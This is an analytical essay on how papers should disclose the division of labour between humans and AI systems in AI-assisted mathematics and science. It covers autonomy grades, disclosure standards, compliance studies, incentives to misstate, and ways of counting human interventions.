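The statement in *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) lists three AI models and where in the paper each one helped. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 helped draft text and analysis in one section and two appendices, and GPT-6 Astra helped refine the algorithm behind the second part of one theorem. Readers who are wary of AI-assisted proofs can use these details, which a letter or percentage would not provide, to decide which parts to read most carefully.

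The authors say precisely where the AI helped, but they use the verb "assisted" for all three models, which leaves the importance of that help unclear. Refining an algorithm, for example, could mean tidying up a constant or finding the step that made the algorithm work.

*Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) has a much shorter statement. The authors say they developed the ideas behind two theorems "through discussions with ChatGPT-6 Astra", which they also used to improve the writing. DeepMind's grades are supposed to classify this kind of work, but the grade depends on what happened in the discussions. The paper is a C if the model proposed a decisive step, and an H if the authors had the idea while explaining their problem to the model. They could settle this by quoting the message in which each idea first appeared.

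Jiang and colleagues propose a more structured alternative. They argue that people should evaluate the whole workflow, including the model and tools, intermediate results, computing resources, human interventions and review history. They sort the evidence under six headings, with separate ones for correctness, originality, significance, and human contribution and provenance. Like DeepMind's two scales, this keeps evidence that a proof is correct from being counted as evidence about who produced it. It would take considerably more work than a letter or a paragraph, since authors would have to keep records throughout the project.

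### How one real statement fits the formats

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. The best earlier method of this kind was very slightly slower, but Aaronson, a computer scientist, describes closing the gap as "a huge open problem for decades". His wife, also a researcher, had spent about two years on it.

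Aaronson quotes two sentences in which the three researchers describe the AI's role. They say the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, on a mixture of its Ultra and Max effort settings) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They then carefully verified the work and afterwards simplified and clarified it.

The table shows how far these two sentences would complete each format.

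| Format | What the sentences supply | What they leave blank |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's autonomy grade | Probably A, since AI produced the main ideas | Whether any of the "minimal" human input was essential |
| DeepMind's significance grade | Nothing | The whole grade |
| Interaction card | The model, its settings, and the checking and rewriting at the end | What people asked, how many times, and the raw prompts and outputs |
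| Agents4Science checklist | Probably D for the main ideas | A grade for writing, since people and AI both seem to have worked on the text |
| Description by section | The name of the model | Which proofs and passages came from the model |

This is better than most one-line autonomy statements. It names the model and its settings, credits the ideas to the AI, and separates what people did during the work from what they did afterwards. It also doesn't exaggerate the human role, which would have been tempting with a problem this famous.

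The Agents4Science checklist fits the paper badly because its stages come from experimental science. A proof has no data to analyse, and the paper's question was decades old, so there was hardly a hypothesis to develop. The authors would have to decide whether finding the main ideas belongs under "hypothesis" or "experimental design", and two teams with identical projects might well choose differently.

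The word "intellectual" probably excludes restarts, other technical repairs and messages such as "continue". It is less clear whether it excludes choosing which of several promising answers to pursue. A mixture of effort settings implies that people used the model at least twice, so somebody probably decided when to switch and what to send next. If they switched because one line of attack looked promising, many mathematicians would call that decision an intellectual contribution.

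Readers can't tell from "minimal" how much people intervened, just as they can't from an intervention count without a counting rule. Two vague suggestions over a week would be minimal by any standard, but thirty messages might also seem minimal to someone who spent years on similar problems without an AI. A number with a note on what it includes would be shorter than the phrase it replaced.

DeepMind's team graded the independent sets paper C. Its card listed finding simpler proofs as a human contribution, but Aletheia had also supplied only an outline of the proof. Khanna, Putterman and Song simplified the AI's work too, which might make their paper a C, but an A seems right if Astra's version was complete and correct before anyone simplified it. The paper should be a C if people found gaps while checking and filled them with new arguments. The two sentences don't show which happened, but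 one more could, such as "We found no errors in the model's proof" or "We repaired two steps".

### Can authors apply the word "essential" consistently?

DeepMind's grades C and A both depend on the word "essential", which can mean at least three things. A contribution might be essential because the result needed it, because the other party (human or AI) could not easily have supplied it, or because it forms part of the final proof. Even in DeepMind's own papers, whether a contribution counts as essential depends on which meaning is used.

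| Contribution | Did the result need it? | Was it hard for the other side to supply? | Is it part of the proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People posed the eigenweights question | Yes | Probably | No |
| People corrected small errors in Aletheia's Erdős solutions | Strictly, yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Aletheia improved the bound in the algorithms paper | No, a weaker bound was enough | Apparently, since several people had done worse | Yes |

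Feng and colleagues treat none of these contributions as essential. They give the eigenweights paper and the Erdős solutions an A despite the human work, and the algorithms paper an H despite the AI's improvement. None of the three meanings explains all of these grades. Feng and colleagues probably judged overall how much each contribution mattered, which is sensible, but another team could weigh the same facts differently and give different grades.

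The second meaning, that human work is essential only when AI can't do it, is also unstable over time. The mathematicians Lee and Seo turned Aletheia's outline into a complete proof for their independent sets paper. No AI system had done this for them, but a stronger model might be able to a year later. The same division of labour would then get an A instead of a C.

The grades still have some use. Nearly everyone would agree that a paper in which AI only searched the literature is an H, and the eigenweights paper is a fairly clear A if the grade concerns only the mathematics. People will disagree about the cases in between, which are likely to be common because researchers talk through their problems with AI models every day. The two coders in Ding and colleagues' audit agreed on the automation level of only half the systems they both graded. Experts can disagree even about correctness.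 Only five of the seven who assessed one of Aletheia's answers to the First Proof problems judged it correct.

Vague wording also lets authors describe the AI's role in whatever way suits their interests. Feng and colleagues point out that AI's proponents have obvious reasons to exaggerate what it can do. They add that mathematicians now have "a somewhat perverse incentive" to overstate the AI's part in their own work, because this brings far more publicity. Other authors may have reason to understate it, for example if they expect reviewers to think less of a paper that relied on AI. So readers can't correct for the bias by assuming that authors always overstate the AI's part or always understate it.

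Borderline cases would remain even with fewer categories. A label with two values, such as "significant" and "non-significant" human involvement, would be quick to apply to a long list of results like Tao's community wiki on Erdős problems, but every disagreement would move a result from one end of the scale to the other.

It would be better for authors to keep the grade as a summary and put a few factual answers beside it:

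- Who posed the question, and had anyone already solved a special case?
- How many messages did people send, and under what counting rule?
- Did any of those messages contain an idea that appears in the final result?
- Who chose among the AI's answers, and how many were there?
- Was the AI's version correct before people changed it?
- Who wrote the published text?

A few lines could answer most of these for the eigenweights paper. People posed the question after an AI model had solved a special case, the card shows three queries with no corrections, and people wrote the text. A reader who thinks posing the question was essential could accept all of these facts and still disagree with the grade of A.

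Researchers could also test how consistent the grades are. DeepMind has published the raw prompts and outputs for its papers, so several mathematicians could grade them independently, without seeing the team's own grades. The independent sets paper and the algorithms paper would be good test cases because Aletheia made a real mathematical contribution to each, yet one got a C and the other an H.

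## Do the rules on disclosing AI use cover human work?

Most researchers are much more likely to face a journal or conference rule requiring them to disclose AI use than a letter grade or an interaction card, which few ever have to fill in. These rules mainly cover what the AI did. Some also cover how people checked its output, but very few cover how people steered the work or chose among results.

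An AI-use disclosure is meant to stop authors from passing off a machine's work as their own, since readers of an ordinary paper credit any unexplained work to its authors. When a paper is presented as autonomous research, readers credit unexplained work to the AI instead. The authors then need an autonomy statement describing what people did, so that human work isn't passed off as the machine's.

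A paper can satisfy a disclosure rule and still tell readers almost nothing about what people did. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reproduces a model sentence that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large society of computer scientists, offers authors. It begins "ChatGPT was utilized to generate sections of this Work" and lists text, tables, graphs, code, data and citations. A team could truthfully use this sentence whether it gave a system a one-line topic and submitted the first paper produced, or supplied the central hypothesis, rejected thirty experimental plans and picked the best of forty drafts.

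More detail about the AI wouldn't solve this. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) want authors to disclose an agent's name, version, training data and precise contributions, such as whether it designed or ran the experiments. They also argue that scientists should supervise an agent as they would a graduate student, expecting mistakes and giving critical feedback. But their disclosure list doesn't include what that supervision involved, so both teams above could truthfully report that the agent designed and ran the experiments.

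### The planned global standard

Four organisations are trying to replace the current mixture of rules with a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure. They are the International Science Council, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), the publishers' association STM and the Global Young Academy, which represents early-career researchers. A core team of specialists in research integrity and publishing is developing the standard through three rounds of consultation.

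In the first round, from December 2025 to February 2026, the team asked what researchers needed and what format would suit them. The preparatory reading, the International Science Council's *Towards a reporting standard for AI disclosure* (2025), already addressed AI contributions at different stages of research as well as in writing. The team held sessions at the World Conference on Research Integrity in Vancouver in May. The second round opened on 9 July with a deadline of 16 October, according to STM's *AI disclosure in research* (2026). The third round, on a draft "Vancouver Standard", is scheduled for late 2026 to early 2027, according to Weaver, Seghers and colleagues on the publishing blog The Scholarly Kitchen.

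STM published its own classification of AI use in September 2025. As its title indicates, it classifies uses in "academic manuscript preparation", so it is a poor fit for a system that also runs the experiments. The global standard is meant to cover every research task that might influence the results, their interpretation or how authors report them.

*Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), the reading for the second round, lists what the team took from the first round. Authors should disclose what they used AI for and how it may have influenced the results. Disclosures should follow a common structure with some room for free description, and their detail should be proportionate to the AI's role. People remain responsible for the research. Disclosure should not become a way to police or punish researchers, and using AI should not in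 itself carry a stigma.

Five questions were still open:

| Question | Proposal or options |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Disclose AI use that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement", but not routine spelling, grammar or formatting |
| Placement | In the relevant sections of the article, in a separate statement, or both |
| Taxonomy | 18 categories of research task, from idea generation to editing |
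| Obligation | Whether authors with nothing to disclose must state this explicitly |
| Responsibility | Whether to require a general statement of responsibility, and how much to report about checking |

An AI research system would easily pass the threshold, because it makes decisions that researchers would normally make. Weaver and colleagues want authors to disclose such decisions even if a person later validated them. They decided against a numerical threshold because nobody has a clear way to calculate what proportion of a result AI influenced. There is no clear way to calculate the percentages on the Agents4Science checklist either.

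The taxonomy also has no category for choosing among outputs, a gap that matters more for human work. A team that used AI to generate 25 ideas and then picked one would report "idea generation", and readers wouldn't learn that anyone had made a choice. Weaver and colleagues also leave out "project management", because they think AI use there is unlikely to affect what an article reports. This is reasonable if project management means scheduling meetings, but not if it includes decisions to stop one project and continue another, like those people signal to Autoscience's Carl.

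Disclosing AI use in the methods section puts the AI's work next to the procedure it affected, while a separate statement is easier to find and compare. A separate statement seems better for human interventions because, although a restart belongs in the methods section, the choice of one draft out of forty has no obvious place in an ordinary article.

The team points out that a paper with no disclosure is ambiguous. The authors may have used no AI, used it only in minor ways, used it substantially without saying so, or never thought about it. A mandatory "null" declaration, similar to "The authors declare no conflict of interest", would remove some of the ambiguity. A similar declaration would work well for human intervention, such as "Nobody intervened between the launch and the final draft", which is short and specific enough to be proved false.

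In its question about responsibility, the team comes closest to asking for a report on human work. A general statement that the authors take full responsibility wouldn't help much, since it would be the same in every paper, but the team also asked whether authors should describe what people reviewed, verified or corrected, who was in charge of this, and whether they kept logs. One of its sample statements describes an author who revised AI-generated survey questions to remove biased wording, then corrected them again after a pilot test. In the terms used here, that statement reports two interventions. If the final standard includes such descriptions, it will cover a good deal of checking and editing, but not the choice of problem or the selection of results.

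The core team is well aware that AI research systems make this more pressing. In their slides for the Vancouver conference, Weaver, Perkins and Seghers, in *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure in Research*, wrote that the problem had changed while they were working on it, from whether AI helped with the text to which decisions people had handed off. They suggested that a disclosure could have three parts: what the AI did, what humans checked, and what nobody could check, such as actions an agent didn't log. They also distinguished four strengths of claim about checking:

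- **Attestation:** "I take responsibility"
- **Review:** "I inspected the output"
- **Audit:** "I checked the process and the evidence"
- **Replication:** "I reproduced or cross-checked the result"

These would be more useful than the usual phrase "the authors reviewed all content", which could describe anything from a quick read to a full replication.

Not everyone wants this much detail. The science journalist Jones (2026) covered the Vancouver meeting for *Science* in *As researchers aim for universal AI disclosure guidelines*. When the organisers proposed that researchers should disclose AI-generated ideas even if they used none of them, dozens of attendees stood under the sign for "strongly disagree" and only a few under "strongly agree". One critic, Adya Misra, thought readers need to know only that authors used AI and take responsibility, and said the rest "seems like a waste of time".

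Misra's argument is a good one for ordinary papers, where readers mostly want to know whether the result is right. It is much weaker when a paper presents the system's autonomy as a finding. If the main claim is that a system made a discovery unaided, then what people did is part of the evidence, and the paper should report it just as it would report a control group.

For now, the standard is meant only for peer-reviewed research articles. It would not cover announcements on companies' own websites, where Sakana AI, Intology and OpenAI all made prominent claims about AI research.

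### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have directly addressed the problem of announcements in the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). The declaration grew out of a conference in Leiden in September 2025, and a working group published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 4,400 people have signed it.

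The working group asks mathematicians to include a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" in their papers. It should cover language models and other machine learning systems, as well as proof assistants and other mathematical software. Authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for citing earlier work. They should actively look for the sources behind an AI's ideas and say so in the paper when they can't attribute an idea satisfactorily.

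This usefully goes beyond most rules by including computing resources. Authors who followed it in full might have to report how much computation a proof took, which would give some indication of how many attempts failed. But the working group leaves the exact form of the section open, so authors could just name the hardware.

The working group worries about hidden human work, but mainly that of earlier mathematicians. It criticises companies and others who announce results in press releases or blog posts, often without a research paper, and who undervalue "the prior human contributions" that made the tools possible. It doesn't ask authors to report who chose the problem, how many prompts they sent or who picked the correct proof. A paper on an AI-generated proof could therefore comply by naming the model, the computing power and the relevant literature, without mentioning that a specialist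 spent a month sorting through wrong answers.

Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that work on AI proofs often moves "behind closed doors" because of commercial interest. The group wants collaborations between mathematicians and companies to meet at least the declaration's standards, but it has no power over companies that decline.

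### What authors disclose in practice

The best evidence on compliance comes from computer science. Mohapatra and Pruthi first examined the policies of 65 leading conferences and found that 35 had rules on AI disclosure. Most of the 35 had borrowed from the rules of four professional societies. None of the four specifies what details a disclosure should contain, and each has made only one to four changes, mostly minor, since introducing its rules in early 2023.

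They then surveyed 109 researchers, who rated how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (always). Respondents rated each task three times: with no mention of human involvement, with high involvement, and with low involvement. Low involvement raised the ratings by about half a point on average, and high involvement lowered them by slightly less. Researchers evidently care how much people did. But under a rule based on these ratings, human involvement would only determine whether authors need to mention the AI, and they still wouldn't have to describe the involvement itself.

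When choosing what a disclosure should include, 71% of respondents wanted authors to declare responsibility and 62% wanted to know the extent of human oversight or contributions, while fewer than half wanted the name of the model. The respondents' average age was under 27, and about half had less than a year's experience of reviewing papers, so senior reviewers might have different priorities.

Mohapatra and Pruthi used a language model to extract and classify 13,867 disclosure statements. These came from 64% of the papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and 40% of those accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing.

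| Task | Average rating (1–5) | Share of ICLR disclosures | Share of EMNLP disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 4.02 | 2.1% | 2.5% |
| Translating a paper | 3.31 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Creating or editing code | 2.96 | 16.1% | 23.3% |
| Editing for readability | Below 2.5 | 96.5% | 81.4% |

Authors mostly disclosed the uses that readers cared about least. Mohapatra and Pruthi note that this may be partly because authors use AI for editing far more often than for other tasks. Their method probably also exaggerates the contrast, because they told the language model to look for dedicated statements about preparing the manuscript and to skip mentions of AI in the methods section. A paper that described its synthetic data only in the methods, where many readers would look for it, would not count as disclosing that use.

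Their results on human responsibility are less sensitive to this problem. Only 23% of ICLR statements and 2% of EMNLP statements included a declaration of responsibility. The human oversight category is broad enough to include both explicit descriptions of people checking the AI's output and bare claims such as "all research ideas were ours". Even if every paper made such a claim, readers would learn little about what people did.

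These claims can be empty. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 ICLR submissions, and overlapping authorship did not account for the repetition. The statement, which an AI-text detector classified as AI-generated, meets every expectation in their survey and includes a claim about human work: "All research concepts, ideas, and analyses were developed and conducted by the authors." This may be true of all 95 papers, but the authors clearly didn't write it to describe their own projects.

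Disclosure rates in journals are much lower. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) cites a review of over 2,000 articles in medical education journals, of which about 2.5% contained an AI-use disclosure. It compares this with a survey in which 81% of researchers said they used AI for some part of their work. Another study, reported in The Scientist's *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, found that the disclosure rate rose from about 0.1% in 2023 to 0.43% in early 2025. Most articles with suspected AI use did not disclose it, whether or not the journal had a policy. That comparison relies on imperfect detection of AI use, but the gap is probably too large for detection errors to explain.

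Surveys of researchers also suggest that some AI use goes undisclosed. Weaver, Seghers and colleagues mention a 2026 survey in which around a third of researchers said they had never disclosed AI use when publishing. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* discusses a 2025 *Nature* survey in which 17% of mid-career researchers admitted using AI to write part of a paper without disclosing it. Another 47% hadn't done so but would be willing to.

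Preprints fall somewhere in between. In *Moving from disclosure to substance in AI transparency*, Zhan and Moore (2026) analysed 10,000 biology preprints from 2024 and 2025. About 26% named a tool without a clear purpose, and only 2.2% named both a tool and what it was for. The true share naming both may be higher, because the software could miss a purpose stated in a different sentence. The overall disclosure rate is hard to interpret because the paper gives it as 54–58% in one place and about 30% in another.

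Because authors so rarely explain what the AI did, a new rule on human work could easily produce more boilerplate. A better form might help. Ahmetoglu and colleagues asked 31 academic authors to write disclosures with and without DAISY, an online form that guides them through questions about their AI use. The statements written with the form were 127 characters longer on average and more complete, and authors felt no less comfortable with them. The study was small and didn't test whether the statements were accurate, but questions about restarts, suggestions and discarded drafts would be easy to add to the form.

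### Incentives to misstate

Researchers writing ordinary papers have several reasons to play down AI's part in the work. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite research in which people judged employees who used AI help as less competent, motivated and hireable than those who relied on human help. Other studies found that academics fear the same reaction from colleagues, and that some people feel guilty about using AI for work they think should take human effort.

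Experiments on research writing have had more mixed results. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe one by Akpinar and colleagues, in which people rated research abstracts that disclosed different amounts of AI involvement. Abstracts written by a person and edited by AI scored highest for clarity, while those written entirely by AI scored lowest for quality and trust. When an abstract had no disclosure, readers speculated about where the text came from, and a disclosure increased trust by ending that speculation.

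Honestly disclosing light AI use may therefore help authors, while disclosing heavy use may hurt them. This gives authors a reason to describe heavy use as light, or to emphasise human editing. The experiment used abstracts, so it can't show how reviewers would treat a full paper with a strong result.

*AI Disclosure Without Protection* points out that publishers regulate what authors must disclose but not how reviewers react to it. The preprint proposes explicit protection from penalties, guidance for reviewers on interpreting disclosures, different treatment for different uses of AI, and a complaints channel. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding disclosures about language support during review, because a statement about translation can reveal that the authors aren't native English speakers. Hiding disclosures would be harder for a paper about an AI research system, because reviewers need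 to know what the humans and the AI each did to judge the main claim.

Some misreporting is probably unintentional. In an experiment that Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe, people did creative writing and idea-generation tasks alone, with AI, or in a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether they or the AI had produced a particular idea or sentence, most often after mixed work. Most research projects last much longer than a week, so an author who writes the autonomy statement from memory at the end could easily get the division of labour wrong.

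Authorship rules also give a team with little to do a reason to make its part sound substantial. Journals generally don't accept AI systems as authors, so at least one person must have contributed enough to qualify. Resnik and colleagues argue that when an agent does nearly all the work, people should contribute more from the beginning or, failing that, add something useful afterwards, such as an audit of the data. This could improve the research.

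Companies that sell AI have the opposite incentive. The Leiden Declaration describes a "strong commercial incentive" to overstate what their products can do. The publicity that Feng and colleagues described can tempt mathematicians too. One project can be subject to both pressures, because its authors may need to emphasise human work to satisfy a journal while their employer wants to emphasise autonomy in the announcement. Comparing the paper with the announcement is then an easy way to find human work that the announcement leaves out.

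### Who could require better reports

**Conferences** can change their rules fastest. ICLR only encouraged a separate disclosure section for its 2026 conference, but its *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* now requires one and also requires some of the information in the submission form. Authors must disclose AI help with tasks such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, interpreting results and supplying critical ingredients of a proof. The policy's sample statement is nearly identical to one that Mohapatra and Pruthi recommend, and it prompts authors to explain how they reviewed the AI's work, for example by having two people test the code.

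This is progress on checking, but ICLR doesn't ask how many runs the authors discarded or who chose which to keep. If an AI produces a substantial falsehood, plagiarism or a misrepresentation, ICLR treats this as an ethics violation by the authors and may reject the paper without review. But the policy has no specific penalty for people who understate their own work.

Journals are revising their rules too. Oxford University Press announced new guidelines in *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026) after a survey found that 74% of researchers were unclear about when to disclose AI use. *PLOS Medicine* published its own update in December 2026. Zhan and Moore want journals to require disclosure of the extent of human review, along with the tool, the stage and the scope of use. Trattner's *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure* (2026) goes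 further and proposes that researchers keep a short record of which choices AI shaped as they work. If they also noted the choices people made, the record would come close to an intervention log, and they would rely less on memory when reporting.

After publication, the options are corrections, retractions and misconduct proceedings. Resnik and colleagues point out that US federal rules allow a finding of research misconduct when someone acted recklessly, even if they didn't intend to deceive. They argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output would qualify, but admit that charging a scientist over an agent's fabrication would be unprecedented. A misleading account of human help would be even harder to prosecute, because people can disagree about what vague words such as "minimal" mean.

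Preprint servers could have a lot of influence, since many claims about AI research appear there before any journal editor has seen them. They could add two or three questions about human work to the upload form. They would struggle to verify the answers, but a public, dated answer would make it harder for authors to change their account later.

**Funders** have done less so far. Research Information's *As AI adoption grows, how should research record it?* reports that two large British funders, UKRI and Wellcome, have indicated that they expect transparency but haven't specified a format. The October 2026 edition of the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) includes recommendations for funders. Funders can ask about failures more easily than journals can, because they pay for a whole project and can require a report even if nothing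 gets published. A grant condition could require researchers to keep a register of attempts from the first day.

None of these bodies has much power over a company that pays for its own research and announces the results on its own website. A journal can require a company to report human work only if the company wants to publish there. Sakana AI's team gave its fullest account of its selections in the supplement to a journal article, about a year after the original announcement.

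## Can intervention reports from different systems be compared?

Even if every team published an honest intervention count, the counts would often mislead readers, who would probably rank the AI research system with the fewest interventions as the most autonomous. The counting rule alone can change the result. In the arithmetic project, the same 14 messages gave counts from 4 to 14 under different rules. Even under a single rule, the count depends on how long the run lasted, how hard the task was, how much people prepared beforehand and how much they knew.

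### Two systems and four measures

In a made-up example, one team spends 200 hours setting up System X, which then runs for one hour with three interventions. Another team spends 10 hours setting up System Y, which then runs for 300 hours with 30 interventions. Each intervention takes five minutes in both cases.

| Measure | System X | System Y | Looks more autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per run | 3 | 30 | X |
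| Interventions per 100 machine hours | 300 | 10 | Y |
| Human time during the run | 0.25 hours | 2.5 hours | X |
| Total human time, including setup | 200.25 hours | 12.5 hours | Y |

All of these figures are accurate, so each team could pick the one that suits it.

Dividing interventions by machine hours to compare a short run with a long one makes slow systems look less dependent on people. If Y's team moved to computers half as fast, the same work with the same 30 interventions would take 600 hours. The rate would fall from 10 to 5 per 100 hours, even though people had helped just as much.

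Machine time also depends on when the counting stops. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, a 2026 paper on a system that attempted that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, reports two totals for one run. The system had used about 1,464 GPU-hours when it had found all six proofs it submitted, and about 4,800 when it had finished the work already in progress. Any rate per GPU-hour would differ more than threefold depending on which total was used.

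Finished work is usually a better denominator. If X and Y each proved the same theorem, the length of the runs wouldn't matter much, and readers could directly compare 200.25 hours of human time with 12.5. If Y proved 20 theorems of similar difficulty in its 300 hours, it needed 1.5 interventions per theorem, compared with X's 3. This comparison works only when the finished items are similar.

A count of zero interventions needs no denominator, but it still needs context. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes Aria, a system that proved 4,257 lemmas (supporting theorems) in about 380 hours. The run required no human action except starting it. But the lemmas were already written in formal language, and a proof checker accepted or rejected every attempt, so nobody had to decide what to prove or whether a proof was right. In the MatHarness catalyst project,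 people had to decide which imperfect calculations to accept, so the project's 16 interventions don't show that MatHarness was a weaker system than Aria.

### Spreading setup over later runs

Counting all 200 hours of setup toward X's first run seems unfair if the team will reuse the tools. If setup takes *S* hours and people spend *h* hours on each run, the average human time per run after *n* runs is *S*/*n* + *h*. This gives 200/*n* + 0.25 hours for X and 10/*n* + 2.5 hours for Y.

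| Runs so far | Human hours per run, X | Human hours per run, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.25 | 12.50 |
| 10 | 20.25 | 3.50 |
| 85 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 2.51 |

X needs less human time per run than Y from the 85th run onwards, provided that all of X's setup is reusable. Some setup isn't reusable. For example, Sakana AI's team wrote a prompt for one workshop that would be little use for a different venue. If 20 of X's 200 setup hours go into framing the specific problem, the team has to repeat those 20 hours for each new problem. X's human time then never falls below 20.25 hours per run, which is more than Y needs even if Y's team repeats all ten hours of its setup every time.

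Teams should therefore report reusable and task-specific setup separately, and divide the reusable part by the number of runs they have made, including failures, not the number they hope to make. A team that expects a thousand runs but abandons the system after three has spent nearly 67 hours of setup on each run.

It is harder to decide how far back to count setup. Almost every team relies on a language model that other people spent years developing, and many also start from someone else's code. Nobody could count all those hours. A practical rule is to count only the team's own hours and name the tools and models it took from others.

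Some reports of autonomy do not count setup. *Bolzano* (2026), which describes a system for open problems in mathematics, classifies five results as "essentially autonomous" on Google DeepMind's scale. By this it means that the system produced the argument after people had prepared the problem. In later experiments, the developers used language models to extract problems from published papers, and added no instructions for individual problems while the system worked on them. One of these experiments covered 420 problems from STOC 2026, a theoretical computer science conference, and produced 41 outputs promising enough for people to assess, of which four were solutions. A log of the solving stage could be equally short for the five results and the later experiments, although people prepared the problems only for the five results.

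### Difficulty and skill

Reports of human help are most informative when the task is hard enough to need it. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2026 test of four AI systems working without human help. Three solved a geometry problem by adapting a proof that its author had already published for a similar one. None made substantial progress on another geometry problem. If people had been free to intervene, the same system might have needed no help with the first problem and dozens of suggestions for the second.

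A count of interventions doesn't measure the person's skill, which matters just as much. An expert may point out in one message a gap that a beginner wouldn't find in thirty. The expert's system would then look more autonomous, even though it received better help.

Even a neutral question can depend on the asker's expertise. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) consider a human reviewer who asks an AI to clarify a technical point, and the AI responds by making its proof more rigorous. They think the proof could still count as autonomous if the transcript shows that the human supplied no mathematical ideas, but they add that, for research problems, only an expert could identify the weak points worth asking about.

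Expert work can also replace computing power. Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff worked by hand with Google's public Gemini 3 Deep Think model on a problem that DeepMind's Aletheia had solved without help. They sampled several outputs and combined the best ones. Their solution matched Aletheia's bound, which was the best possible, with much less computing. Reporting only the amount of computing would make their method look far more efficient, while reporting only the number of interventions would make Aletheia look better.

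### California's count of human takeovers

Self-driving cars are the best-known precedent for counting interventions. For years, California required companies testing these cars on public roads to report their "disengagements", along with the miles they drove. California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defines a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode in either of two situations:

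- the technology has failed
- safety requires the test driver to take immediate manual control

People naturally divided the miles by the disengagements. Google reported that its miles per disengagement requiring immediate manual control rose from 785 in late 2014 to 5,318 a year later, and presented this as steady progress. A consumer group responded that the remaining disengagements showed why the cars still needed licensed drivers. Both could be right, because the figure shows a trend but not what level is safe enough.

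Comparing companies was harder. A mile on an empty highway is much easier than a mile in a crowded city centre, and a cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one. Companies also had to judge which takeovers were necessary for safety. If a driver took control near a school just in case, one company might report it and another might not.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* for its new regulations describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", which is broader than the rule's own definition. Companies may well have disagreed about what to count too.

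In regulations it approved on 28 April 2026, the California DMV dropped disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights" (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Companies must instead report cases where a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The regulations also expand collision reporting and require data on miles travelled.

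The new rule should exclude many harmless takeovers, but someone still has to decide whether a system failure caused each one. A similar rule for research would count repairs and corrections of scientific errors, but not routine approvals. That count would be a reasonable measure of reliability but a poor guide to who deserves credit, because a researcher can contribute the best idea in a paper when nothing has gone wrong.

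Ranking systems by interventions could also change how people behave. A test driver who wants a good figure might wait too long before taking over. A researcher might let a run continue with a known mistake, then correct the paper and call it editing. Counting edits as interventions would remove the advantage of waiting, but researchers would still have a reason to avoid useful corrections.

### Assisted and unassisted laboratories

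Self-driving laboratories offer a better model in one respect, because researchers have proposed reporting how these laboratories perform both with and without human help. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) defines a self-driving laboratory as one that autonomously selects, carries out and analyses physical experiments within a defined domain. King traces the idea to Eve, a drug-discovery robot.

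In 2024 the chemical engineers Amanda Volk and Milad Abolhasani proposed performance metrics for self-driving laboratories. One is operational lifetime, which they divide into assisted and unassisted lifetime. They also separate what a laboratory has demonstrated from what it could do in theory.

Suppose a laboratory needs a chemical that spoils after three days, and it runs for 30 days because a technician keeps replacing the chemical. The laboratory's demonstrated unassisted lifetime is three days and its assisted lifetime is 30. Reporting only the assisted lifetime would leave out the technician's nine visits, while reporting only the unassisted lifetime would make the equipment look less durable than it is.

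Reports on different AI research systems could all give the number of interventions and the length of the run. Suppose system X had three interventions in one hour and system Y had 30 in about 300 hours. X's run is divided into four stretches, so its longest unassisted stretch lasted between 15 minutes and an hour. Y's run is divided into 31 stretches, at least one of which lasted about 9.7 hours or more. Y therefore worked alone for far longer at a stretch than X's entire run, which readers could not tell from the intervention counts alone.

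A long unassisted stretch isn't necessarily productive. A system could spend ten hours on an analysis that a person later throws away. Replacing a spoiled chemical and suggesting a new hypothesis both end an unassisted stretch, but they are different kinds of intervention. The length of a stretch is most useful if teams also state what the system completed in that time and what kind of intervention ended it.

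### First Proof

None of these measures adjusts for difficulty, so it helps to give different systems the same task. This is hard to do with real research. As Feng and colleagues point out, research problems are effectively "single use", because once a solution is online, any system with internet access can find it.

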